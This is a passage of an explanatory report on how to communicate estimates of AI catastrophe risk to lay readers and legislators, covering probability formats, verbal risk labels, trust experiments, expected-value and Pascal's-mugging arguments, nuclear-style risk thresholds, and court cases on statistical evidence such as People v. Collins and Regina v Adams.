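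A count can also look more exact than the judgement behind it. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, or from 10 to 400 futures in 1,000. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. "About 50 in 1,000" is therefore fairer than "51 in 1,000", and the range should come immediately after it.

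A writer could instead say "about 50 chances in 1,000", which keeps the single future and most of the simple arithmetic but may be harder to understand. In the studies that McDowell and Jacobs used to compare frequencies with chances, an estimated 40 per cent of people solved problems stated as frequencies, compared with 19 per cent for problems with the same structure stated as chances. Both estimates have very wide margins of error. A writer could also keep using counts of futures after explaining once that the futures are imaginary and that the counts express one person's confidence.

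Writers should also explain that people can affect the outcome, because a thousand futures may sound like a lottery whose result Parliament can't influence. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises depend heavily on how companies and governments respond to early accidents. If a new law made those responses faster, the counts would change.

### When experts use words instead

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Two months earlier, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. He judged current models to be low-risk.

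A senator can't tell from these statements which man is more worried. Christiano's "high" could mean 15 per cent or 70. Hubinger gives only a lower limit, so his estimate could also be either. They are also talking about different events, since machines could take over without killing everyone, and about different periods. If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, 10 per cent in ten years would be about 3 per cent in three.

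When people call a risk "high", they often combine how likely the event is with how bad it would be. Even a 3 per cent risk might count as high. An airline would ground a plane that had a 3 per cent chance of crashing, but few people would cancel a picnic over a 3 per cent chance of rain. When the word covers both likelihood and severity, a reader can't tell whether a disagreement is about the probability or about how much to fear the event.

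The best evidence on how people interpret probability words comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines its probability terms numerically. "Very likely" means above 90 per cent, for example, and "very unlikely" means below 10 per cent. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues asked people to read sentences from an IPCC report and say what probabilities they thought the terms meant. The participants' answers differed substantially from the official definitions, even when they had the definitions to consult.

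Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the test in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Readers typically placed the terms too close to 50 per cent, taking "very likely" to mean less likely than the scientists intended and "very unlikely" to mean more likely. When the numerical range appeared beside the words in each sentence, readers across languages came closer to the official meanings and distinguished better between the terms.

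Budescu's two studies suggest that a glossary at the back of an AI report won't help much and that the number should go in the sentence. They also show that word choice matters a lot for small probabilities. Carlsmith's original 5 per cent is "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, but he called it a "disturbingly substantive" risk. Both descriptions are defensible, since the scale doesn't measure how bad the outcome is, but a minister who heard only one would form a different impression depending on which it was.

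Carlsmith has since combined words with a number in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), where he wrote that technology of the kind companies like Anthropic are building has a "significant (read: double-digit)" probability of destroying humanity's future. "Double-digit" rules out 2 per cent, which some readers would call significant, but still allows anything from 10 to 99 per cent.

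A range of probabilities can express a vague worry and still be more informative than a word. "Somewhere between 10 and 60 per cent" is very imprecise, but it tells a listener more than "high" does. There are still reasons to use words. A number can suggest a measurement that nobody made, and the way a survey asks for P(doom), a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, can change the number people give. Someone who has only a vague worry may also feel unable to say more than "high".

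People can still interpret a probability to fit what they already believe when it is given as a number. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which people's beliefs about climate change and gun laws affected how they interpreted numerical ranges. Readers may likewise treat an estimate of "1 to 40 per cent" for AI risk as 1 if they already dismiss the risk, or as 40 if they are already frightened.

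### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Authors may leave out the range because they fear that readers will trust them less if they include it. Van der Bles and colleagues tested whether this happens in five experiments with 5,780 people in total. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a minimum and a maximum, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. All participants then rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

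| What the text gave | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| A single figure | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no measurable effect on trust in the writers, and its small effect on trust in the number could be due to chance. The sentence reduced both kinds of trust. When the researchers pooled four of the experiments, the range slightly reduced trust in the number (by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the sentence) but left trust in the source almost unchanged. A small loss of trust in the number is reasonable, because readers who learn that a figure is uncertain should rely on it less.

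Readers learned from the sentence that the figure might be wrong but not by how much, which may be why it did more harm. Writing about AI often includes the line "These estimates are highly uncertain", which also leaves out how large the error might be.

Readers may trust a range less when it appears without a central estimate. In one experiment, a news story reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Readers trusted the number about as much when the story added a range of 17,000 to 215,000, even though the top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom. They trusted it less when the story gave only the range. For Carlsmith's argument, that would favour "about 5 per cent, with a range from 1 to 40" over "from 1 to 40 per cent".

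The results also held outside the laboratory and on a contested subject. In the last experiment, the BBC News website randomly showed readers different versions of a real article about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% did not reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians. In an experiment about migration, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less overall, but stating the uncertainty did not affect them differently from other people.

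*Paper Summary*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, concludes that expressing uncertainty in numbers to the public "is fine". That is a fair reading for official statistics, but it may not hold for estimates of human extinction. The study it summarizes, by van der Bles and colleagues, used facts about the present and recent past that could in principle be checked, and the sources were official reports and civil servants. An estimate of human extinction is a forecast, often from a researcher the reader has never heard of, and its range can run from a risk small enough to probably ignore to one large enough to justify stopping everything. Readers might reasonably conclude from that range that the researcher doesn't know. A new experiment would have to test whether they also come to distrust the researcher.

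Kerr, Schneider and colleagues later tested openness more broadly in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022). They gave people in the UK either a persuasive message or a balanced one that covered risks as well as benefits and stated what was uncertain. Readers found the two messages equally trustworthy for COVID-19 vaccines, but found the balanced one more trustworthy for nuclear power. People who started out neutral or opposed preferred the balanced message on both subjects.

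However, people who read the persuasive message voted for nuclear power more often than those who read the balanced message, although they rated what they had read as less trustworthy. An AI safety group that judged its briefings only by how many legislators they won over might therefore drop the uncertainty range and not notice any loss of trust.

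## Do lay readers accept expected-value reasoning about extinction?

A legislator who accepts that the risk is about 5 per cent still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. Many policy proposals base the amount on a comparison of expected values. Some readers don't understand the comparison, and others understand it but reject it.

### A rule for precautions

Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cost L. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. A precaution that costs C and lowers the probability by d has an expected cost of C + (p − d) × L. The precaution has the lower expected cost when d × L is greater than C.

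Suppose a $20 trillion loss has a 2 per cent chance of happening, and a government could halve that chance for $50 billion. Doing so would cut the expected loss from $400 billion to $200 billion, saving four times the amount spent.

The rule depends only on how much the risk falls, not on the original 2 per cent. Cutting a risk from 2 to 1 per cent is therefore worth the same as cutting it from 40 to 39, and a risk that nobody can change justifies no spending. The saving is also an average that no government will ever see. In 1,000 imagined futures, the precaution reduces the number of disasters from 20 to 10. In the other 990 futures, a minister has spent $50 billion without changing whether a disaster happens.

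### What is the loss worth?

The example gave a figure of $20 trillion, but human extinction has no agreed price. Economists often start with what people pay to reduce their own risk of dying. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use similar figures to judge safety rules.

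Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies expected-value reasoning to AI. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. After allowing for how well the spending might work, he finds that spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year is justified in most of his scenarios. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it.

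In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year US programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. Valued at $7 million each and discounted because the benefit comes later, those lives are worth $646 billion.

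Most of their assumptions are cautious, but the 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgement. They call it a low bar and think 0.5 is a better estimate. With the cautious figures, the programme would fail the test if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 points, so a sceptical legislator should ask where the 0.1 came from.

Neither calculation counts the generations that extinction would prevent, and including them makes L far larger. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold at least 10^16 (ten million billion) human lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in ten billion would then save a million lives in expectation. If L has no upper limit, someone can choose an L large enough to outweigh any cost, however small d is.

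Shulman and Thornley think voters in a democracy would not accept everything this argument implies. It could require governments to cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, and voters would soon remove a government that tried. Shulman and Thornley advise people who care about the distant future to argue for ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead.

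### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named the problem "Pascal's mugging", and Bostrom (2009) later turned it into a short dialogue with the same title. The victim is Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued that the infinite rewards of heaven make it worth betting on God.

A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with ten times its value. Pascal refuses. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers him extra happy days of life instead of money. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, and values the money in his wallet at one happy day. So the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion days, which at those odds is worth 100 days on average. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

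Philosophers disagree about where Pascal went wrong in the dialogue "Pascal's Mugging". He says that his utility has no upper limit and that he doesn't believe in risk aversion, and one reply is to reject either claim. If there is a limit to how good an outcome can be, the mugger may be unable to promise enough to justify handing over the money. But near that limit, saving another billion lives would count for almost nothing.

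Another reply is that bigger promises are less believable. When the mugger offers 20,000 livres, Pascal himself says he doubts the man has that much money. This reply protects him only if the probability shrinks at least as fast as the promise grows. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises Pascal instead to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility.

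Pascal could also treat very small probabilities as zero, but he would then ignore small risks that add up. Lewis (2023), in *Most*, small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, estimates that crossing a road once without looking adds about an 8-in-a-million chance of serious injury. Someone who ignores every risk below 1 in 100,000 would never look, although the danger over a lifetime of crossings is substantial.

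The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* objects that people reason badly about chances like one in a sextillion, and that if they counted chances this small, they would have to consider every other bizarre possibility too. Nobody can add up all such effects, which include the chance that making a stranger late home from work might change which child he conceives, and that the child might become the wisest person in history.

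The problem arises even without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub justifies his request for a pint of beer using only plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it.

Pascal's mugging is also a communication problem. A legislator has good reasons to resist the mugger's argument that "even if the chance is tiny, the stakes are so high that we must act." If it appears in a report that also estimates the risk at 5 per cent, she may conclude that the whole case for action depends on it.

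### High risks and small contributions

Lewis says that most people who work on AI safety don't think the risk is tiny, so the comparison with Pascal's mugging doesn't apply to them. He suggests that it fails for any probability above about one in a million, since people routinely take precautions against risks that small. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 5 per cent.

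That figure is p, the probability of catastrophe, but the rule depends on d, the chance that acting makes a difference. The post *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* illustrates this with a story. At the end of time, God will flip a coin to send everyone to heaven or hell. A stranger in an alley says he can fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. The risk of hell is 50 per cent, but you would still refuse, because the chance that paying him makes any difference is minute.

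The post also argues that one person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe isn't that small, since most readers are only a few introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company. A commenter adds that many tiny contributions can add up to a large reduction in risk, and that it would be foolish for everyone to refuse to contribute because each contribution is tiny.

The objection is weaker still when a government is deciding. Shulman and Thornley's 0.1 percentage points is one chance in 1,000, a thousand times Lewis's threshold. But that figure is only their estimate, and surveys of how likely people think a catastrophe is don't show how much a particular law would reduce the risk.

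### How bad would extinction be?

Schubert and colleagues tested whether ordinary people judge the loss from extinction in the way that arguments about the long-term future require. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 per cent and everyone dying. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the original version of the question, expected most people to choose the first, though he would have chosen the second.

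The table shows the percentage who chose the second difference, and so judged extinction uniquely bad. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. The participants were 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

| Version of the question | British | American | Students | Focused on existential risk |
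|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| With a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a near-perfect future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

In a world of 8 billion people, the first difference amounts to 6.4 billion deaths and the second to 1.6 billion, so anyone who measures the loss in deaths should choose the first. Someone who also counts all the later generations may choose the second. Both can have the arithmetic right, because they disagree about what to include in the loss, L.

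Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long run. The zebra and sterility versions, designed to draw less attention to the victims, raised the figures, although the increase for sterility among Americans could be due to chance. The reminder that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and go on to a long future, but could not recover from extinction, roughly doubled the figures. Some readers had therefore apparently not considered the future before the reminder.

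Even with the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans chose the first difference. Some of the others may have changed their answers simply because being asked to "remember" the long-term consequences suggested which answer the researchers wanted. The last version of the question also described a future without war, crime or sadness. Responses to it show that people care how good the future would be, but people writing about AI can't honestly promise them such a future.

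People who already worry about existential risk gave, without prompting, the opposite answer from the public. Many people who write AI risk reports probably think the same way, and could easily leave out the premise about future generations because it seems too obvious to state.

### Large numbers of lives

Raising the number of lives at stake may not make readers care more. In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, researchers scanned the brains of 25 people as they read headlines about threats to one to tens of thousands of lives. Brain responses to financial risks grew with the amount of money. Responses to lives at risk in the participants' own country weakened as the numbers rose, while responses to lives at risk abroad were strongest for moderate numbers. The amounts participants said they would pay to help were similarly insensitive to scale.

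The study was small, and its headlines were about thousands of deaths, far fewer than extinction would involve. But the result is consistent with research on charitable giving. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* describes emotion as an on/off system that responds to images and stories and is relatively insensitive to numbers. A reader who relies on emotion will not treat the loss of 8 billion people as 8,000 times worse than the loss of a million.

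### A lesson in expected value

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans and 143 people in China how likely human extinction is within about a century. The median answer was 5 per cent in the American group and 15 per cent in the Chinese group. They also asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve the very highest priority, and the median answers were 30 and 40 per cent.

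In another sample, 251 Americans ranked eight goals for society. Preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes.

These answers don't show that people reject the rule, which recommends any precaution that saves more than it costs. A government can follow it and still spend far more on hospitals. The first American group also said what share of the world's income should go towards reducing extinction risk. Their median answer was 11 per cent, well above the 1 per cent a year that Jones found justified for AI in most of his scenarios.

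Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. They asked some of a group of 1,000 Americans to first consider a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the median probability at which they would give preventing extinction top priority from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. But it barely changed how they divided limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare and education.

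The most direct test involved another 568 Americans. Half of them spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do, using examples such as a volcano that is unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands. Of those trained, 85 per cent solved at least two of three practice problems. The researchers then told them to use the method on extinction.

On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), people given a short lesson in expected value averaged −0.69 and people without it averaged −0.68. Those given the lesson also thought extinction less likely, with a median estimate of 5 per cent compared with 12 per cent. Such a lesson may therefore make readers less worried about extinction rather than win their support.

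Coleman and colleagues offer three possible explanations. People may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, they may already have been reasoning in roughly this way, or their priorities may be too fixed for calculation to affect. The experiment can't distinguish between these.

It also left out part of the rule, the amount by which the money would reduce the risk. Two-thirds of the participants agreed that society could meaningfully reduce the risk, but nobody asked them by how much. Someone could fully understand the lesson, put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, and still prefer to fund schools because she thinks the money would barely change that figure.

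### Insurance, safety margins and limits

Writers often replace the formula with something familiar, and insurance is the obvious choice. It keeps C and L, since a household pays a small, certain amount because of a large, unlikely loss. But it drops d, because a policy doesn't make a fire less likely. It only pays compensation afterwards, and extinction would leave nobody to compensate. A sprinkler system would be a closer comparison because it makes the loss less likely.

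People also buy insurance because they are averse to risk, which the expected-value rule doesn't account for. If a $300,000 house has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down this year, the expected loss is $300. An insurer that also has to pay its staff might charge $400. The owner loses $100 on average by buying the policy, but she buys it because losing the house would ruin her. A reader who accepts the comparison with insurance therefore hasn't necessarily accepted the rule.

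Airliners have more than one engine and can land safely if one fails, although Lewis puts the failure rate at about one per 400,000 flight hours. Pilots also train for failures that most of them will never experience. Lewis points out that people admire this diligence and don't accuse the pilots of falling for Pascal's mugging, even though any single precaution prevents very few crashes.

However, the comparison with L and C disappears. A second engine seems sensible, but that intuition doesn't explain why the aircraft shouldn't have ten. Engineers also use tests and past failures to learn how large a safety margin to leave, and AI takeover has no such record.

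An acceptable-risk limit still uses the probability p, but applies it to a specified type of harm. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below one in a million. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, set a relative goal. For someone living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents.

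A legislator can apply such a limit without calculating an expected value. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 per cent over about fifty years is roughly 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times the level the British regulators call unacceptable. The comparison is rough because losing power permanently isn't the same as dying, and his figure is one person's judgement.

The limit leaves out C, d and the size of L. It doesn't show how much it would cost to meet or whether anyone knows how to meet it. The British figures concern one person's risk, so they are the same whether an accident would kill a single neighbour or a whole city. Koessler and colleagues explain that whoever sets a limit has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety matters, and how to handle uncertainty. A reader who sees only "1 in 10,000" can't tell how the regulator made those choices.

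AI companies have mostly set limits on capabilities, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, rather than on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's framework for naming dangerous capabilities without stating the maximum risk the company would accept. Koessler and colleagues want companies to state that maximum and use it to help choose the capability limits, but for now would still base most decisions on capabilities because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable.

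### Misunderstanding or disagreement

An easier problem, where the loss has an agreed price, can show whether a reader has followed the expected-value rule. Suppose a $3 million wall lowers the chance of a $100 million flood by 5 percentage points. The expected saving is $5 million. A reader who thinks the wall costs more than it saves on average has missed this, and a clearer explanation should help. It should also help a reader who hadn't realised that the argument about extinction counts future generations.

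A reader who reasons correctly about the flood wall may still reject the same reasoning about extinction. She may think that people who will never exist lose nothing from extinction. She may also give priority to people who are suffering now, which Coleman and colleagues suggest could explain some of their results. Explaining the argument more clearly won't answer either objection, because she already understands it.

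A lay reader may object to trading lives against benefits at all. Jones notes that in his earlier work, which used similar reasoning, fairly large risks of killing everyone could be worth taking if AI also reduced ordinary mortality. A reader can follow every step of that argument and still be appalled, because the people who would bear the risk never agreed to it. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of those affected as one possible test of whether a risk is acceptable, separate from any limit on its size.

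Many Americans seem to prefer a strict standard for AI development. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults, most of whom did not support developing human-level AI until someone proves it safe and controllable. The survey may overstate this preference, since the institute campaigns on the issue and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing with a statement. But if their answers are taken literally, these people wanted a limit, and a better explanation of expected value would not necessarily change their minds.

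A writer can sometimes avoid the disputed premise. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80 per cent of the American years of life their programme would save are those of people already alive. Those years alone are worth about $517 billion, more than the programme's $400 billion cost, so a reader who gives no weight to future generations can check the case by her own values.

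## What happened when courts and safety inquiries were given formal arguments?

Jurors, judges and regulators have had to act on formal arguments, whereas nobody in Coleman and colleagues' experiment had to act on the lesson in expected value. Courts and inquiries also keep records of what they heard and what they did about it.

### One chance in 12 million

In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. A neighbour saw a white woman with a blond ponytail run to a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, a married couple who roughly fitted the description. Brooks couldn't identify either of them, and the neighbour was unsure about Malcolm at a police line-up.

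The prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain the product rule, which gives the chance that several independent events all happen by multiplying their separate chances. The prosecutor then proposed a chance for each feature of the couple. The encyclopedia entry *People v. Collins* lists these figures.

| Feature | Proposed chance |
|---|---|
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
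| White woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| White woman with blond hair | 1 in 3 |
| Yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

The product is 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor called his figures conservative and said the true chance was more like one in a billion. The jury convicted both defendants.

Malcolm appealed, and the Supreme Court of California reversed his conviction in *People v. Collins* (1968). The court found no evidence for any of the six probabilities. The instructor had said he couldn't give a probability for a car being yellow, so the prosecutor had supplied one. The court did not object to mathematics in trials generally.

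The features had not been shown to be independent either. The court pointed out that most men with beards probably have moustaches too. If one man in ten has a beard, and nine in ten of those also have a moustache, then 9 per cent of men have both. Multiplying the frequency of beards (1/10) by that of moustaches (1/4), as if the two were independent, gives only 2.5 per cent.

The prosecutor also presented 1 in 12 million as the chance that the Collinses were innocent, when at best it was the chance that a random couple would fit the description. In an appendix, the court calculated how likely it was that a second couple also fitted. If the area had 12 million couples, one would fit on average. Of 1,000 such areas, about 368 would have no matching couple, 368 would have exactly one and 264 would have more than one. The neighbour saw a matching couple, which rules out the first 368. In 264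 of the remaining 632 areas, or about 42 per cent, another couple could have committed the robbery.

This calculation also rests on a weak premise, that there were 12 million couples. The court admitted that nobody could determine the number, and it had no better evidence for its figure than the prosecutor had for his estimate of how common yellow cars were. With 4 million couples, the court's formula gives 16 per cent, which would still leave reasonable doubt.

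The judges wrote that the "mystique" of the demonstration had undoubtedly impressed the jurors, but they had no testimony from jurors to support this. They knew that the jury had taken five ballots, and the defence lawyer seemed to them to have no training in mathematics.

People can make the same mistake without a formula. In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of smothering her two baby sons. *Statistics and the Law* (Dawid, 2008) describes how the paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that a family like hers had a 1 in 8,500 chance of losing a baby to unexplained natural causes. Multiplying that figure by itself gave 1 in 73 million for two deaths. But brothers share genes and a home, so one such death makes another more likely. Some studies put the chance of a second death after a first at 1 in 1,700, which would make the chance of both about 1 in 14 million.

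Dawid, a statistician who advised Clark's defence, thinks the trial court made another, far more important error by never considering how rare two murders in one family are. Applying Meadow's method to official figures puts the chance at about 1 in 2 billion. Among 2 billion such families, about 27 would lose two babies to natural causes and one would lose two to murder. On these figures alone, the chance that Clark was guilty was about 3.5 per cent. Dawid considers the murder figure as unreliable as Meadow's, and uses it only to show which comparison the jury needed.

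At Clark's first appeal, the judges refused to hear Dawid and another statistician in person. One judge said the matter was "hardly rocket science". They dismissed the appeal, and Clark stayed in prison until 2003, when a second appeal succeeded mainly because of medical evidence that a pathologist hadn't disclosed. The phrase "one in 73 million" is ordinary English, and the newspapers treated it as proof of her guilt.

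### Should jurors see the mathematics?

Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) is the best-known case for keeping such calculations out of trials. Tribe, a Harvard law professor with a degree in mathematics, had helped draft the *Collins* opinion as a law clerk. He was responding to a proposal to show jurors how to combine a statistic with the rest of the evidence. He thought that supporters had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematics in trials, and that impressive numbers would overshadow evidence that nobody can measure, such as a witness's honesty.

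Tribe argued that even if mathematics made verdicts more accurate, it would conflict too much with other values. The *Collins* prosecutor had illustrated this conflict when he told the jury that life would be intolerable unless they accepted the risk of occasionally convicting an innocent person.

Saks and Kidd replied in *Human Information Processing and Adjudication* (1980) that jurors who aren't given quantitative methods must rely on intuition, which has its own biases. A later reply, quoted in LLRX's *Calculating Justice* (2013), is that courts must make sure the mathematics is sound because forensic evidence increasingly depends on data analysis. A criminal case in England in the 1990s showed how hard it is to follow either policy.

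### Bayes' theorem and a box of calculators

Denis Adams stood trial for rape in 1995. His DNA matched the attacker's, and the prosecution said that only one man in 200 million would match by chance. But the victim didn't pick him out of an identity parade, his appearance didn't fit her description, and a former girlfriend gave him an alibi. His lawyers worried that the DNA figure would overwhelm the evidence in his favour, so they called the statistician Peter Donnelly to explain how to combine the two.

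Donnelly used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising odds when there is new evidence. It multiplies the earlier odds of guilt by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the defendant is guilty divided by its probability if he is innocent. The odds of guilt rise if the ratio is above 1 and fall if it is below 1.

Aitken and Taroni (2008), in *Fundamentals of statistical evidence*, give the numbers that the jury heard. The starting odds were 200,000 to 1 against guilt. The victim's failure to identify Adams had a probability of 0.1 if he was guilty and 0.9 if he was innocent. For the alibi, the probabilities were 0.25 and 0.5. The defence argued that one man in 20 million might match by chance, giving a likelihood ratio of 20 million. In one line:

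Odds of guilt = 1/200,000 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.25/0.5 × 20,000,000 ≈ 5.6

Odds of 5.6 to 1 are an 85 per cent probability of guilt, or about one chance in seven that Adams was innocent. The result depends heavily on the DNA figure, which the two sides disputed.

| Chance of a random match | Odds of guilt | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 million (prosecution) | 56 to 1 on | 98% |
| 1 in 20 million (defence) | 5.6 to 1 on | 85% |
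| 1 in 2 million (defence's lowest) | 1.8 to 1 against | 36% |

In *Regina v Adams* (1996), the Court of Appeal allowed Adams's appeal against his conviction by a jury, but criticised the evidence his own side had introduced. The judges said that jurors evaluate evidence by common sense, not with a formula. Two jurors might agree on how convincing an alibi is but choose different percentages for it, and averaging them would represent neither juror's view.

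Jurors would disagree about the alibi even without percentages, and numbers can show them how much the disagreement matters. But the court was right that 0.25 and 0.5 weren't measurements. Donnelly had offered them as reasonable values, and the jurors had no data for choosing better ones.

The defence went further at the retrial, where jurors received calculators and a form with spaces for their own probabilities, according to Balding's *Probable cause?* (1997). They convicted Adams again. The Court of Appeal dismissed his second appeal in October 1997 but called this kind of evidence "a recipe for confusion, misunderstanding and misjudgment". *R v Denis Adams (No.2)* (1997), a note by the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, summarises the ruling as keeping complex theorems out of straightforward rape cases because they distract the jury.

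Neither verdict shows that jurors were confused, and English juries deliberate in secret. A juror who applied the formula correctly and believed the prosecution's DNA figure would have reached 98 per cent and voted guilty, but a juror who ignored the form could also have voted guilty.

### Counting the men who match

In July 1996, between Adams's two appeals, the Court of Appeal approved a different way to explain DNA evidence. The case, *Regina v Doheny, Adams*, involved a different Adams. The judges wanted to prevent the prosecutor's fallacy, which mistakes the chance that an innocent person would match for the chance that a matching person is innocent.

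Jurors can misread a match in the same way that most MPs misjudged the virus test. A match, like a positive test, proves little until jurors know how many innocent people would also match.

The judges recommended telling jurors that the evidence points to "probably only about four or five males" in the area and that the defendant is one of them. The jury then decides, on all the evidence, whether he or one of the others left the stain. Jurors don't need a formula, because the size of the group shows how much the match proves. If 26 men in the country share the profile, a match proves little when the defendant was at the other end of England. But if he was near the scene, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for another of the 26 to have been there too.

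This version is more accurate than the fallacy and easier to remember, and laboratory research on natural frequencies gives some reason to expect it to help. But if the match probability is 1 in 200 million and the country has 30 million men, the expected number of other matching men is 0.15. Jurors might round that to zero and conclude that the defendant must be guilty. It would be more accurate to say that 100 countries of this size would contain about 15 other matching men, but that is stranger to imagine. The direction also leaves out laboratory mistakes and how much weight to give an alibi.

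In *R v Dlugosz* (2013, published by The National Archives), the Court of Appeal held that an expert can give an opinion on the significance of evidence without basing it on statistics, as long as it has another reliable basis.

### What mock jurors do with a likelihood ratio

Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, gave 541 American adults a case much like Adams's. The victim couldn't identify the suspect, he didn't fit her description, and he had a believable alibi. When participants first read that a forensic test had been inconclusive, 3.6 per cent voted guilty. Some then read that the suspect's DNA was consistent with evidence from the scene, and others read that his shoe was.

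The expert expressed the strength of the evidence in one of three ways: the chance of a match (one person or pair of shoes in 100, or one in a million), a likelihood ratio (100 or a million), or a verbal label ("moderate" or "very strong" support). DNA evidence led 24 per cent of participants to convict, compared with 10 per cent for shoeprints. In a combined analysis of both kinds of evidence, stronger evidence led to more convictions only when the expert gave the chance of a match. According to the abstract, however, this result applied only to shoeprints, and verdicts responded to the strength of DNA evidence in every format.

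NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* describes another experiment, by the psychologist Kristy Martire, in which mock jurors found likelihood ratios of 450 and 495,000 similarly incriminating. Evidence described as giving "weak or limited" support for guilt made them think guilt less likely, when it should have made it seem slightly more likely.

Participants who treated ratios of 450 and 495,000 alike may have been allowing for laboratory error rather than misunderstanding the numbers. If a juror thinks that laboratories wrongly report a match one time in 1,000, the two ratios fall to about 310 and 1,000. The larger one falls so far because a laboratory error is then much more likely than a coincidental match. Thompson and Newman asked participants how likely a coincidence, a laboratory error and a frame-up were, and found that the weight participants gave to DNA was consistent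 with their answers. By the same standard, participants gave shoeprints too little weight. Mistakes such as the confusion behind the prosecutor's fallacy were also common.

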